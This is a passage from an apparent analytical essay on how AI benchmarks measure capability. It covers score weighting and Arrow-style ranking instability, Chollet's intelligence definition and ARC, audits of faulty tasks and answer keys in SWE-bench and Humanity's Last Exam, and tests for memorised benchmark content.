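Model B wins if the two subtests count equally, and model A wins if every task counts equally. Both methods are ordinary averaging. If bug fixing has weight w and code review has weight 1 − w, A scores 80w + 50(1 − w) and B scores 60w + 75(1 − w). The two are equal when w is 5/9, so A is ahead whenever bug fixing counts for more than about 56%. We therefore can't say which model is the better software engineer without a view on how much of software engineering is bug fixing. The separate scores are still meaningful, and someone who only needs bugs fixed should pick A. If A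 had been ahead on both subtests, it would have won under any weights.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, say that benchmarks generally follow "unspoken utilitarian principles" when they rank systems by mean score. With a mean score, a point gained on one task offsets a point lost on any other. Kiri Wagstaff objected that the same percentage can mean very different things on different tasks. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding which mushrooms to eat would want 99% or more.

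### Varied tasks and unstable rankings

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) found that including a greater variety of tasks makes the problem of how to weight them worse. They compare a benchmark to an election in which the models are the candidates and each task is a voter who ranks them.

Their mathematical result adapts a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns benchmarks that look only at the order of the models on each task and ignore the size of the gaps. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining those orders can meet all of these conditions:

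- No single task always determines the overall order.
- If every task places A above B, A is above B overall.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two, so it stays the same when other models join or leave.
- The method works for every logically possible combination of orders.

Many leaderboards rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Win rates meet the first two conditions but not the third because, as with average ranks, adding new models can change the order of two existing ones.

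The theorem does not apply to benchmarks that average the scores themselves. The trade-off in the paper's title is an empirical finding about seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, and the theorem does not establish it.

Zhang and Hardt measure diversity by how much the ranking of the models differs between tasks. With n tasks and m models, they add up each model's ranks over all tasks, then sum the squared differences between these totals and their mean to get Σ. Diversity is 1 − 12Σ/(n²(m³ − m)). It is 0 if all tasks give the same ranking. For models A and B in the table it is 1, because each has one first place and one second place, so their totals are equal.

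To measure sensitivity in benchmarks that average scores, the researchers calculate the effect of replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers. All models would score at chance on that part, so the gaps between them would shrink but their order on the task would stay the same. In the table, B leads by 25 points on code review and trails by 20 on bug fixing. If half of the code-review key became random, B's lead on code review would shrink to 12.5 points, and A would have the higher average across the two subtests. The researchers use an algorithm to search for the mixture of random answers that would change each benchmark's overall ranking most.

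More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and sensitivity. GLUE had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst mixture reversed the order of 11% of all pairs of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six quite different tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst mixture reversed 54% of the pairs among its top 100 models. Some of its diversity probably came from the models, since it had a lower bar for entry than GLUE. For the win-rate benchmarks, the algorithm instead chose which weaker models to add to disturb the order of the top fifth. The correlation there was weaker, at 0.61, perhaps partly because some scores were missing and had to be estimated.

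The table shows why this pattern occurs. If models rank in the same order on every task, any set of weights gives the same winner. Otherwise, the overall ranking is a compromise that depends on the weights. A benchmark made of one task copied a hundred times would have a perfectly stable ranking, but it would cover very little.

Zhang and Hardt call the random answers an "irrelevant" change because they preserve the order of the models on every task. But making half of a task's answer key random is arithmetically the same as halving the task's weight, and a reasonable person might care a great deal how much code review counts. The experiment is better understood as measuring how much the ranking depends on the weights, which remain undecided. It also searches for the worst case, and can make almost the entire key of some tasks random. When at least half of every key was kept intact, the search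 still moved one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard by about 45 places, but it reversed the order of only 13% of model pairs. A moderate disagreement about weights would therefore leave most comparisons between two models unchanged, even on a very mixed benchmark.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that Arrow's last condition is unrealistic for benchmarks, because real rankings follow patterns. They studied how to combine several measures of the same models, such as accuracy, speed and brevity, on MMLU's 57 subjects. They found the trouble that Arrow's theorem predicts in 51 of the subjects, where models beat one another in a circle, leaving no winner. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two of three, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two of three.

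A circle cannot arise, however, if the models can be placed in a line so that, on each measure, one point is best and models rank lower the further they are from it in either direction. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues tried, all 57 subjects met this condition. A coherent overall ranking is therefore sometimes possible, and benchmark makers can check for it in advance. The study doesn't show that different tasks, such as bug fixing and code review, fit the same pattern. But scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, which gives some reason for optimism about tasks too. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a single statistical dimension accounts for 67.1% of the variation across benchmarks, though only 32.0% across individual tasks.

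### Useful tests without an agreed definition

Human intelligence tests have no agreed list of contents either. In the 1980s, two dozen prominent psychologists each gave a somewhat different definition of intelligence. Binet and Simon had built the first intelligence test in the early twentieth century for a practical purpose, to distinguish children with mental disabilities from those with behaviour problems. Modern tests combine many kinds of task, and psychologists establish their validity partly by showing that the scores predict things people value, such as success at school. Chollet, who recounts this history, considers the field's results among the most reproducible in psychology.

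He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fitness test might have people run 100 metres, run a marathon, swim, do sit-ups and throw basketballs. Experts would argue about the list, and no theory requires it to include basketball. The results would probably still correlate, and the total would help identify who is fit. But it would not show that a fit person can handle every physical task, since no human body could survive on the surface of Venus.

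This is a good answer to the demand that a test start from a theory, and good predictions could justify a loosely assembled AI benchmark too. But tests that work for people don't automatically work for AI. Psychologists assume that nobody practises for an intelligence test, whereas AI developers usually know the tasks in advance. In the 1960s, Evans wrote a program that solved the geometric analogies found in such tests. The program followed the method Evans had worked out, so its score was evidence of his intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, which indicates an ability to learn other things, but the same inference fails for a program built to play chess.

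### Chollet's definition

Chollet therefore distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. His example of skill without intelligence is a huge table that stores a good move for each of many situations in a video game. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited recorded play, such a table could master the game and still be useless for anything else. A less extreme case is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

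He turns the distinction into a formula. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over all tasks in a chosen scope, of

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of a task's solution that the system contains before it starts to learn. Experience is the amount of new and relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when neither the starting system nor the simplest program that handles the training examples goes far towards a solution. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, one that has priors of 0.1 and requires experience of 0.2 scores three times as high as one that has priors of 0.3 and requires experience of 0.6. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that does a given job, which no general method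 can find. The formula serves as a guide to designing tests.

Chollet's definition does not remove the problem of weights. "Value" in the formula is the importance that people attach to each task, and Chollet says that preferring one scope to another is "entirely subjective". He chooses tasks that matter to humans. The definition does specify which causes of a high score are irrelevant, namely built-in knowledge and large amounts of practice, which is more than most general-purpose benchmarks specify.

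Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with his definition. The test-taker sees a few examples of how one coloured grid changes into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles use no language and assume only knowledge thought to be innate, such as a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The ARC Prize Foundation has since published two successors. The latest, which it describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of games without instructions, scored on how efficiently a system acts compared with people.

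In March 2026, people could solve all of these games, and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, as well as 98.5% and 95.8% on the two earlier versions, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. These systems can now work out unfamiliar games from very little play. It is harder to say how much their intelligence in Chollet's sense has risen, because the score takes into account experience within the game but not what the model learned in training.

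Some of the earlier low scores also had little to do with the ability to learn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with software that let it keep notes and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics when it did badly on the same games.

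*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions Chollet's definition, granting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubting that it is all there is to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Because Chollet has stated what the tests are for, this worry could be answered by showing that systems that do well on the puzzles also need less practice than other systems to learn quite different things, such as an unfamiliar programming language or a new office procedure.

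## Audits of the test items and their answer keys

Someone has to read a benchmark's tasks to find out whether they are fair and whether the answer key is right. Several groups have done so for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. All of them found faults, though their estimates of how many differ a good deal.

### What the tasks in SWE-bench Verified ask for

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, described the benchmark's contents for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The developers who screened the 500 tasks in 2024 estimated that an engineer who knew the codebase could finish 91% of them within an hour and all but three within four hours. The gold patches change five lines on average for tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, and 50 lines for tasks estimated at one to four hours. These time estimates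 may be optimistic. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are too few to correct the other estimates.

The tasks are also very similar. Brand and Denain cite an analysis by Amazon that classed 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Nearly half come from the web framework Django, so a model that knows Django well has an advantage on those tasks. The five largest projects supply over 80% of the tasks, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

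The benchmark is this narrow because of how its tasks were selected. Requiring fixes to come with tests favours small, isolated bugs, and later screening removed vague issues, although engineers often get vague requests at work. Brand and Denain conclude that the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can fix small, well-described problems in familiar Python projects. They add that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence of that ability. They also defend the inclusion of issues that already suggest a solution, since real bug reports often do.

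Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. Five leading systems had all failed 85 of the tasks. Brand and Denain read 40 of these and judged 14, or 35%, invalid. If the same share of all 85 is invalid, that makes about 30 tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. Extending the rate to tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. That estimate now looks too low, and Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page. According to the same page, not all tests have used the full 500 tasks. Epoch leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its computers, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

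### OpenAI's audit of the tasks that models failed

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. OpenAI ran its model o3 on every task 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked every fault that any of them reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks: overly strict tests in 35.5%, underspecified tasks in 18.8%, and assorted problems in 5.1%.

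OpenAI's example of an overly strict test is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue because pyreverse's diagrams ignored type hints, which programmers add to specify what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, even though the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model can make pyreverse draw the right diagram and still fail, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks any diagram.

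The underspecified task, sympy-18199, concerns SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function, which looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root 0 when the remainder is 0. The original pull request fixed three separate issues and also extended the function to non-prime moduli. The task description includes only one of the three issues, but the hidden tests cover all of them. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

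The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that o3 had trouble with, and it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 by legitimate means, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best system scored 80.9%, less than three points below that. It failed about 95 tasks, and as many as 82 of those failures could have been due to flawed tasks. On this reading, scores had levelled off mainly because few fair tasks remained unsolved.

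The 83.6% ceiling is only an estimate. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model may still solve some of them. It may guess the name that a test expects, or work it out from other names in the project. It may also remember the original fix from its training data, and OpenAI found evidence of this in all the leading models it probed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, a model that also solved all the sound tasks would score 89.8%.

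OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Overly strict tests cannot have been much of an obstacle on those tasks, but some of the tests may be too lenient. Outsiders can't easily check the audit. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks it had judged faulty, and argues that no leaderboard should appear without a record of which tasks are faulty.

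### Strict tests lower scores and lenient tests raise them

A test can go wrong by rejecting a correct patch or by accepting a wrong one. Suppose that a model's patches are really correct on a share c of the tasks, that the tests reject a share s of the correct patches, and that they accept a share l of the wrong ones. The pass rate is then

c(1 − s) + (1 − c)l

In an invented example, a benchmark's tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of the tasks scores 63 + 9 = 72%, which is close to the truth only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A better model that is right on 95% of the tasks scores 85.5 + 1.5 = 87%, eight points too low, because it produces few wrong patches for the tests to accept. The real gap of 25 points between the models therefore appears as a gap of 15. The same pattern holds with other numbers as long as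 the tests have the same error rates for both models. Scores bunch together because accepting wrong patches mostly helps weak models, while rejecting correct ones mostly hurts strong models.

It is harder to prove that a test is too strict than that it is too lenient, because a single wrong patch that passes exposes a lenient test, while a patch that fails may just be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, found a way to check whether a test is too strict by running code. They first had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every task's description and tests and rate how far the tests go beyond the description. They flagged a task only if both models rated it as mildly or significantly overspecified, which covers both of OpenAI's main kinds of fault. Among tasks that human auditors had already labelled, this method flagged 89% of the faulty ones and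 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%.

One of the 117 comes from Django. A form field for choosing dates crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, and the only request in the issue is to stop the crash. The hidden test requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0". A programmer might reasonably return whatever the user typed, as the field already does with other invalid dates, but that solution fails the test.

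Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the tests for the flagged tasks so that they no longer enforced unstated details. They regraded 2,186 patches from the 30 best submissions. Each patch had failed the original tests for the fix but had not broken anything else. With the loosened tests, 61% passed. Loosening almost any test lets more patches pass, so they also required Claude to loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged. Of the failed patches on those tasks, 29% now passed, most of them on just five tasks.

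Counting all the newly passing patches as correct would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points. These figures are upper bounds, because some of the patches may be wrong in a way that the loosened test no longer checks. The model that loosened the tests had also been one of the two judges. Even so, the gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the failures were undeserved. The rank of 28 of the 30 submissions would also change, by up to ten places. But no submission would gain more than 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points, on any other, so a lead larger than that on the original benchmark would remain.

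If all 117 flagged tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 76.6%, but the best systems had already scored higher. On average, the 30 leading submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

Other researchers have looked for tests that are too lenient. Aggarwal and Hu describe SWE-ABS, a project that produced stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the same 30 submissions. At that rate, a submission's score of 75% would fall to about 60%, whereas loosening the overly strict tests might raise it to about 84%. Nobody has yet graded the submissions with both corrections. Even patches that pass a sound test may not be acceptable to the people who run a project, who would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches that METR (2026) studied.

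### SWE-bench Pro and the withdrawn recommendation

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited those tasks too and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each of these several times. They could run the tests and explore the project's code, which helped them judge whether a model could have inferred an unstated requirement from context. A researcher made the final decision on each task, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were counted as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the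 automated analysis. They counted 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after five months, without naming a replacement.

The main kinds of fault were overly strict tests, underspecified tasks, tests that cover too little, and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

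These figures seem to contradict the scores. If 249 tasks are broken and models can pass only the 482 sound ones, the highest possible score is 65.9%. With 200 broken tasks, it is 72.6%. Yet a model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, including at least 56, and perhaps more than 100, that auditors considered broken.

Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, human reviewers most often chose low test coverage as the fault, which doesn't stop a model from passing. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling to about 75%, still below 80.3%. To pass the other broken tasks, models must have guessed or inferred the unstated detail, remembered the fix, or found it somewhere. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models had copied solutions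 from a project's history. The reviewers may also have been too harsh on some tasks. The ceiling is therefore a reason to read the tasks behind a high score, but not a firm limit on what a model can score.

OpenAI may also have missed some lenient tests. The day after it recommended SWE-bench Pro, an independent auditor who had reviewed 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help warned against the switch. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums, requires that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. The auditor also found a task whose tests are wrong. The programmers of a tool called Flipt had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of", and the tests date from before they noticed, so a model that implements the operator correctly fails. OpenAI's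 filter relied partly on records of models' failures, so it would tend to find strict tests rather than lenient ones, because a wrong patch that passes isn't recorded as a failure.

Scale AI, the data company that created SWE-bench Pro, published a repaired version in October with another company, Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did not dispute that the benchmark had serious faults, but they ran their own audits. AI agents compared the instructions with the tests and examined why four strong systems had failed. The audits flagged 200 tasks, the same number as OpenAI's pipeline, but did not draw on OpenAI's list. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the flags. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. The rewritten instruction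 went into the benchmark only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

By the end of a final review, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 | lowers them |
| Requirement that the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | lowers them |
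| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | lowers them |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | raises them |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | raises them |
| Other | 15 | 6 | unclear |

The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but this isn't an error rate comparable to OpenAI's 30%. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of the project's entire collection. The 141 tasks with unstated requirements are closer to what OpenAI was looking for.

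On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing only four. One of the tasks it could now pass comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. The hidden test expects an application to appear as "Sample", but the old instructions led models to call it "Sample.app". No system that Dan and colleagues had tried on the old version solved the task, but all five they tested solved it once the instructions said to drop the ending. This is persuasive evidence that the old instructions caused the failures on this task. The overall rise from 80.3% to 99.4% does not isolate the effect of faulty tasks, because the models were also newer, 89 tasks had been removed, and the models may have seen the original fixes in training.

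The repaired benchmark still distinguishes weaker systems, which score as low as 87.2%, from stronger ones. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, the same systems score from 52.9% to 98.0%. Dan and colleagues warn against reading small differences among the top systems as differences in capability.

Newer benchmarks have similar problems, even when their tasks do not come from old pull requests. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 task descriptions omit a requirement that the reference solution meets but most passing solutions do not. In the two of these tasks that it examines closely, the official tests pass every solution, so the omission does not lower the models' scores, but it is unclear whether those solutions do what the task's author wanted.

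### Wrong answers in exam keys

Errors in an exam's answer key, like overly strict tests in a coding benchmark, cause correct answers to be marked wrong. For MMLU-Redux, reviewers checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The rate varies by subject, and in virology they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. A model that knew every right answer would therefore score around 94% on the original key. An error rate of this size makes no difference to a comparison between 44% and 80%, but it matters for Gemini's 0.2-point lead over the estimate for human experts, because it is about thirty times as large as that lead.

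Humanity's Last Exam has a higher error rate, probably in part because of how its makers collected the questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts got through, and the makers published 2,500. The 550 best questions earned prizes of $500 or $5,000.

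A filter that keeps only questions models fail selects hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models are marked wrong on 20% of the sound questions and 98% of the faulty ones. Out of every 100 questions, 19 sound ones and about 5 faulty ones remain, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 20%. For Humanity's Last Exam, expert reviewers examined the questions after this filter, but the makers did not expect them to check the full solution to every one. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

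*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit by FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature. FutureHouse had its own search agent and independent experts compare the official answers to the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images against published research. Peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

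The makers of Humanity's Last Exam replied when they published the benchmark in *Nature* in January 2026. They had recruited students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full, and removed or revised questions with similar faults after the first round. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, found a rate of about 18%. Had they counted a question as faulty whenever a single reviewer objected, that rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. In several cases one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the official answer. They added that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

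This reply explains much of the difference between 18% and 29%, and it is a good reason not to rely on any one expert for questions this obscure. Disagreement remains about the answers to nearly one question in six. The makers say that other well-known benchmarks have similar rates, but that doesn't make small score differences on any of them trustworthy. They set up a way for readers to report errors and promised a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

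In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and its answer separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and a team at Alibaba made the final decisions. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 using proposals from two independent groups of experts, and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

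Zhai and colleagues accepted only 668 questions, 27% of the total, but the other 73% are not all wrong. The group was cautious about accepting anything ambiguous, and also looked for faults in the written explanations that accompany the answers, which don't affect scores. If scores rose by about 35 points on the faulty questions and by 8 or 9 points overall, and did not change elsewhere, then roughly a quarter of the questions had faults that affected the result. That is higher than the makers' figure of 15.4%, though the two groups counted different things. Models also helped find and repair errors, which may have pulled the key towards the answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but this could still explain some of the rise in scores.

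### Faults that editing can't repair

A wrong key is an example of construct-irrelevant variance, and people can repair it by correcting the answer, stating the missing requirement or loosening the test, and then regrading the old responses. This work is expensive, but AI agents are making it cheaper. OpenAI notes that the agents can now find faults that were previously impractical to look for at scale.

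Correcting an answer key does not fix construct underrepresentation, which is a test's failure to cover enough of the ability it is meant to measure. Even if every test in SWE-bench Verified were perfect, the benchmark would still consist mostly of small bug fixes. "Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score on its benchmark would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Measuring the missing abilities requires new tasks and often a different way of grading.

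Repairs can make a test narrower. The easiest ways to fix a vague task are to delete it or to state what it leaves out, and both mean the model no longer has to deal with vagueness. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks by stating requirements that the tests already enforced, which makes the grading fairer but removes some of the work of deciding what the software should do. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers objectively. They were cautious with more subjective fields and classed those questions as unsettled. Dropping the unsettled questions makes the exam cleaner but reduces its coverage of the humanities.

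## Experiments that change the test conditions

Reading the tasks can reveal an unfair test, but not how a model arrived at an answer that passed. To find that out, researchers change something about the test and see what happens to the score. If the score measures an ability, it should stay nearly the same when the change doesn't affect that ability. For example, a pupil who can do division should do just as well when a problem is about pears instead of apples.

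Most changes are less harmless than that one. New tasks may be harder than the ones they replace, and renaming all of a project's files slows down even a programmer who knows it well. The best experiments therefore also make the same change to tasks that the model can't have seen in training. If its score falls on the old tasks but not on the unseen ones, the most likely reason is that it was familiar with the old tasks.

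### What models remember of SWE-bench

Alongside its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked for signs that models had memorised the tasks. For each task, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had access to the task description, the gold patch and the tests, and could use up to 15 turns to try different ways of asking. Another model judged how much task-specific detail the answers revealed. A further check of the strongest cases was meant to ensure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

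All three models reproduced details of some tasks, though the published examples are not equally convincing. Gemini received only the number of a Django task about usernames that end in a stray line break. It returned the corrected pattern for valid usernames, character for character, and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which nearly states the fix. But it also added a check for a missing password, which is in the gold patch and not in the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and a condition from the astronomy library Astropy. The gold patch deletes those lines, so any model that takes the test can read them in the old code. The quotation is good evidence that Opus had seen Astropy's source code, but weaker evidence that it had an unfair advantage.

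Memory matters more on tasks whose tests require something the description omits. One of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 noted in its written reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and wrote its code accordingly. A present-day Django expert might know this too, but the programmer who first fixed the issue could not have looked it up.

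OpenAI concluded that rising scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The probe doesn't establish that by itself, because it doesn't show what share of the tasks each model recalled or how that affected scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate a share in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and checked its replies for details it hadn't yet received. Every model tested gave some sign of prior knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it might have guessed. The models recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

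Even when the share of tasks a model remembers is reliably known, how much memory inflates its score depends on how many of those tasks it could have solved anyway. Suppose a model remembers the fix for a share m of the tasks, and would have solved a share a of those without memory. Memory then adds at most m(1 − a) to its pass rate. If m is 18%, that is less than 4 percentage points for a model that could have solved 80% of the remembered tasks anyway, and about 11 points for one that could have solved 40%. The same amount of memorisation can therefore inflate a weak model's score more than a strong one's.

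By September 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97%, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026). Vals AI, a company that tests models, now lists the benchmark as archived. A model with that score passes about 485 of the 500 tasks, including at least 67 of the roughly 82 in which OpenAI's audit found serious faults. The pass rate can't show how many of those faulty tasks the model solved from memory.

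### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

If a model can do part of a task without being given the information the task requires, it must be getting that information from somewhere else. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

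| Source of the issues | o3, all issues | o3, issues that don't mention file paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

These figures come from the paper's charts. Its abstract gives 53% as the most that any model achieved on the other projects.

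Much of this ability doesn't come from SWE-bench, since o3 also found the file about half the time in projects that the benchmark doesn't include. Developers name files after what they do, so an issue about RidgeClassifierCV in scikit-learn's linear_model module almost names the file. The small gap between SWE-bench Verified and the rest of SWE-bench also has an explanation other than memorization, because the reviewers who created Verified removed vague issues. The drop on newer issues from the same projects is stronger evidence of memorization, although those issues may be harder to match to a file.

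Liang and colleagues also removed whole functions from files, asked models to rewrite them, and measured what share of the five-token sequences in the new code matched the human fix (a token is a word or a piece of one). Claude Opus 4 matched 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on the newer issues. On Verified, the Claude models' functions were closer to the fixed code than to the buggy code, but on the newer issues, most models' functions were closer to the buggy code. Having seen the older fixes could explain that reversal more easily than familiarity with a project's style.

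In a simpler test, the models received the lines just before each change and had to write what came next. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12% to 32% of the tasks. This is weaker evidence, because many fixes are only a line or two long and a competent programmer would sometimes write the same thing.

File names are reasonable clues to a bug's location, but a benchmark score can hide how much a system depends on them. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same Qwen model to pick the faulty file from a list of 100. One version was given the file names and up to 50 opening lines of each file, while the other received only the names. They scored 57.0% and 55.7% respectively on SWE-bench Lite, so they looked about equally good. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes, the version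 with access to the opening lines still scored 39.7%, while the names-only version scored 0.3%.

Real projects don't replace all their file names with codes, but they do rename some files. For 862 issues in which the faulty file had been renamed at some point, Chen, Lao and colleagues showed a model the file's oldest name instead of its current one, and accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points. Stronger systems may not need the names at all. When models could search a project and open complete files, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped steeply with coded names, while the newer gpt-6.1-sol's stayed steady over 193 issues.

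### Leaving out the tasks a model has probably seen

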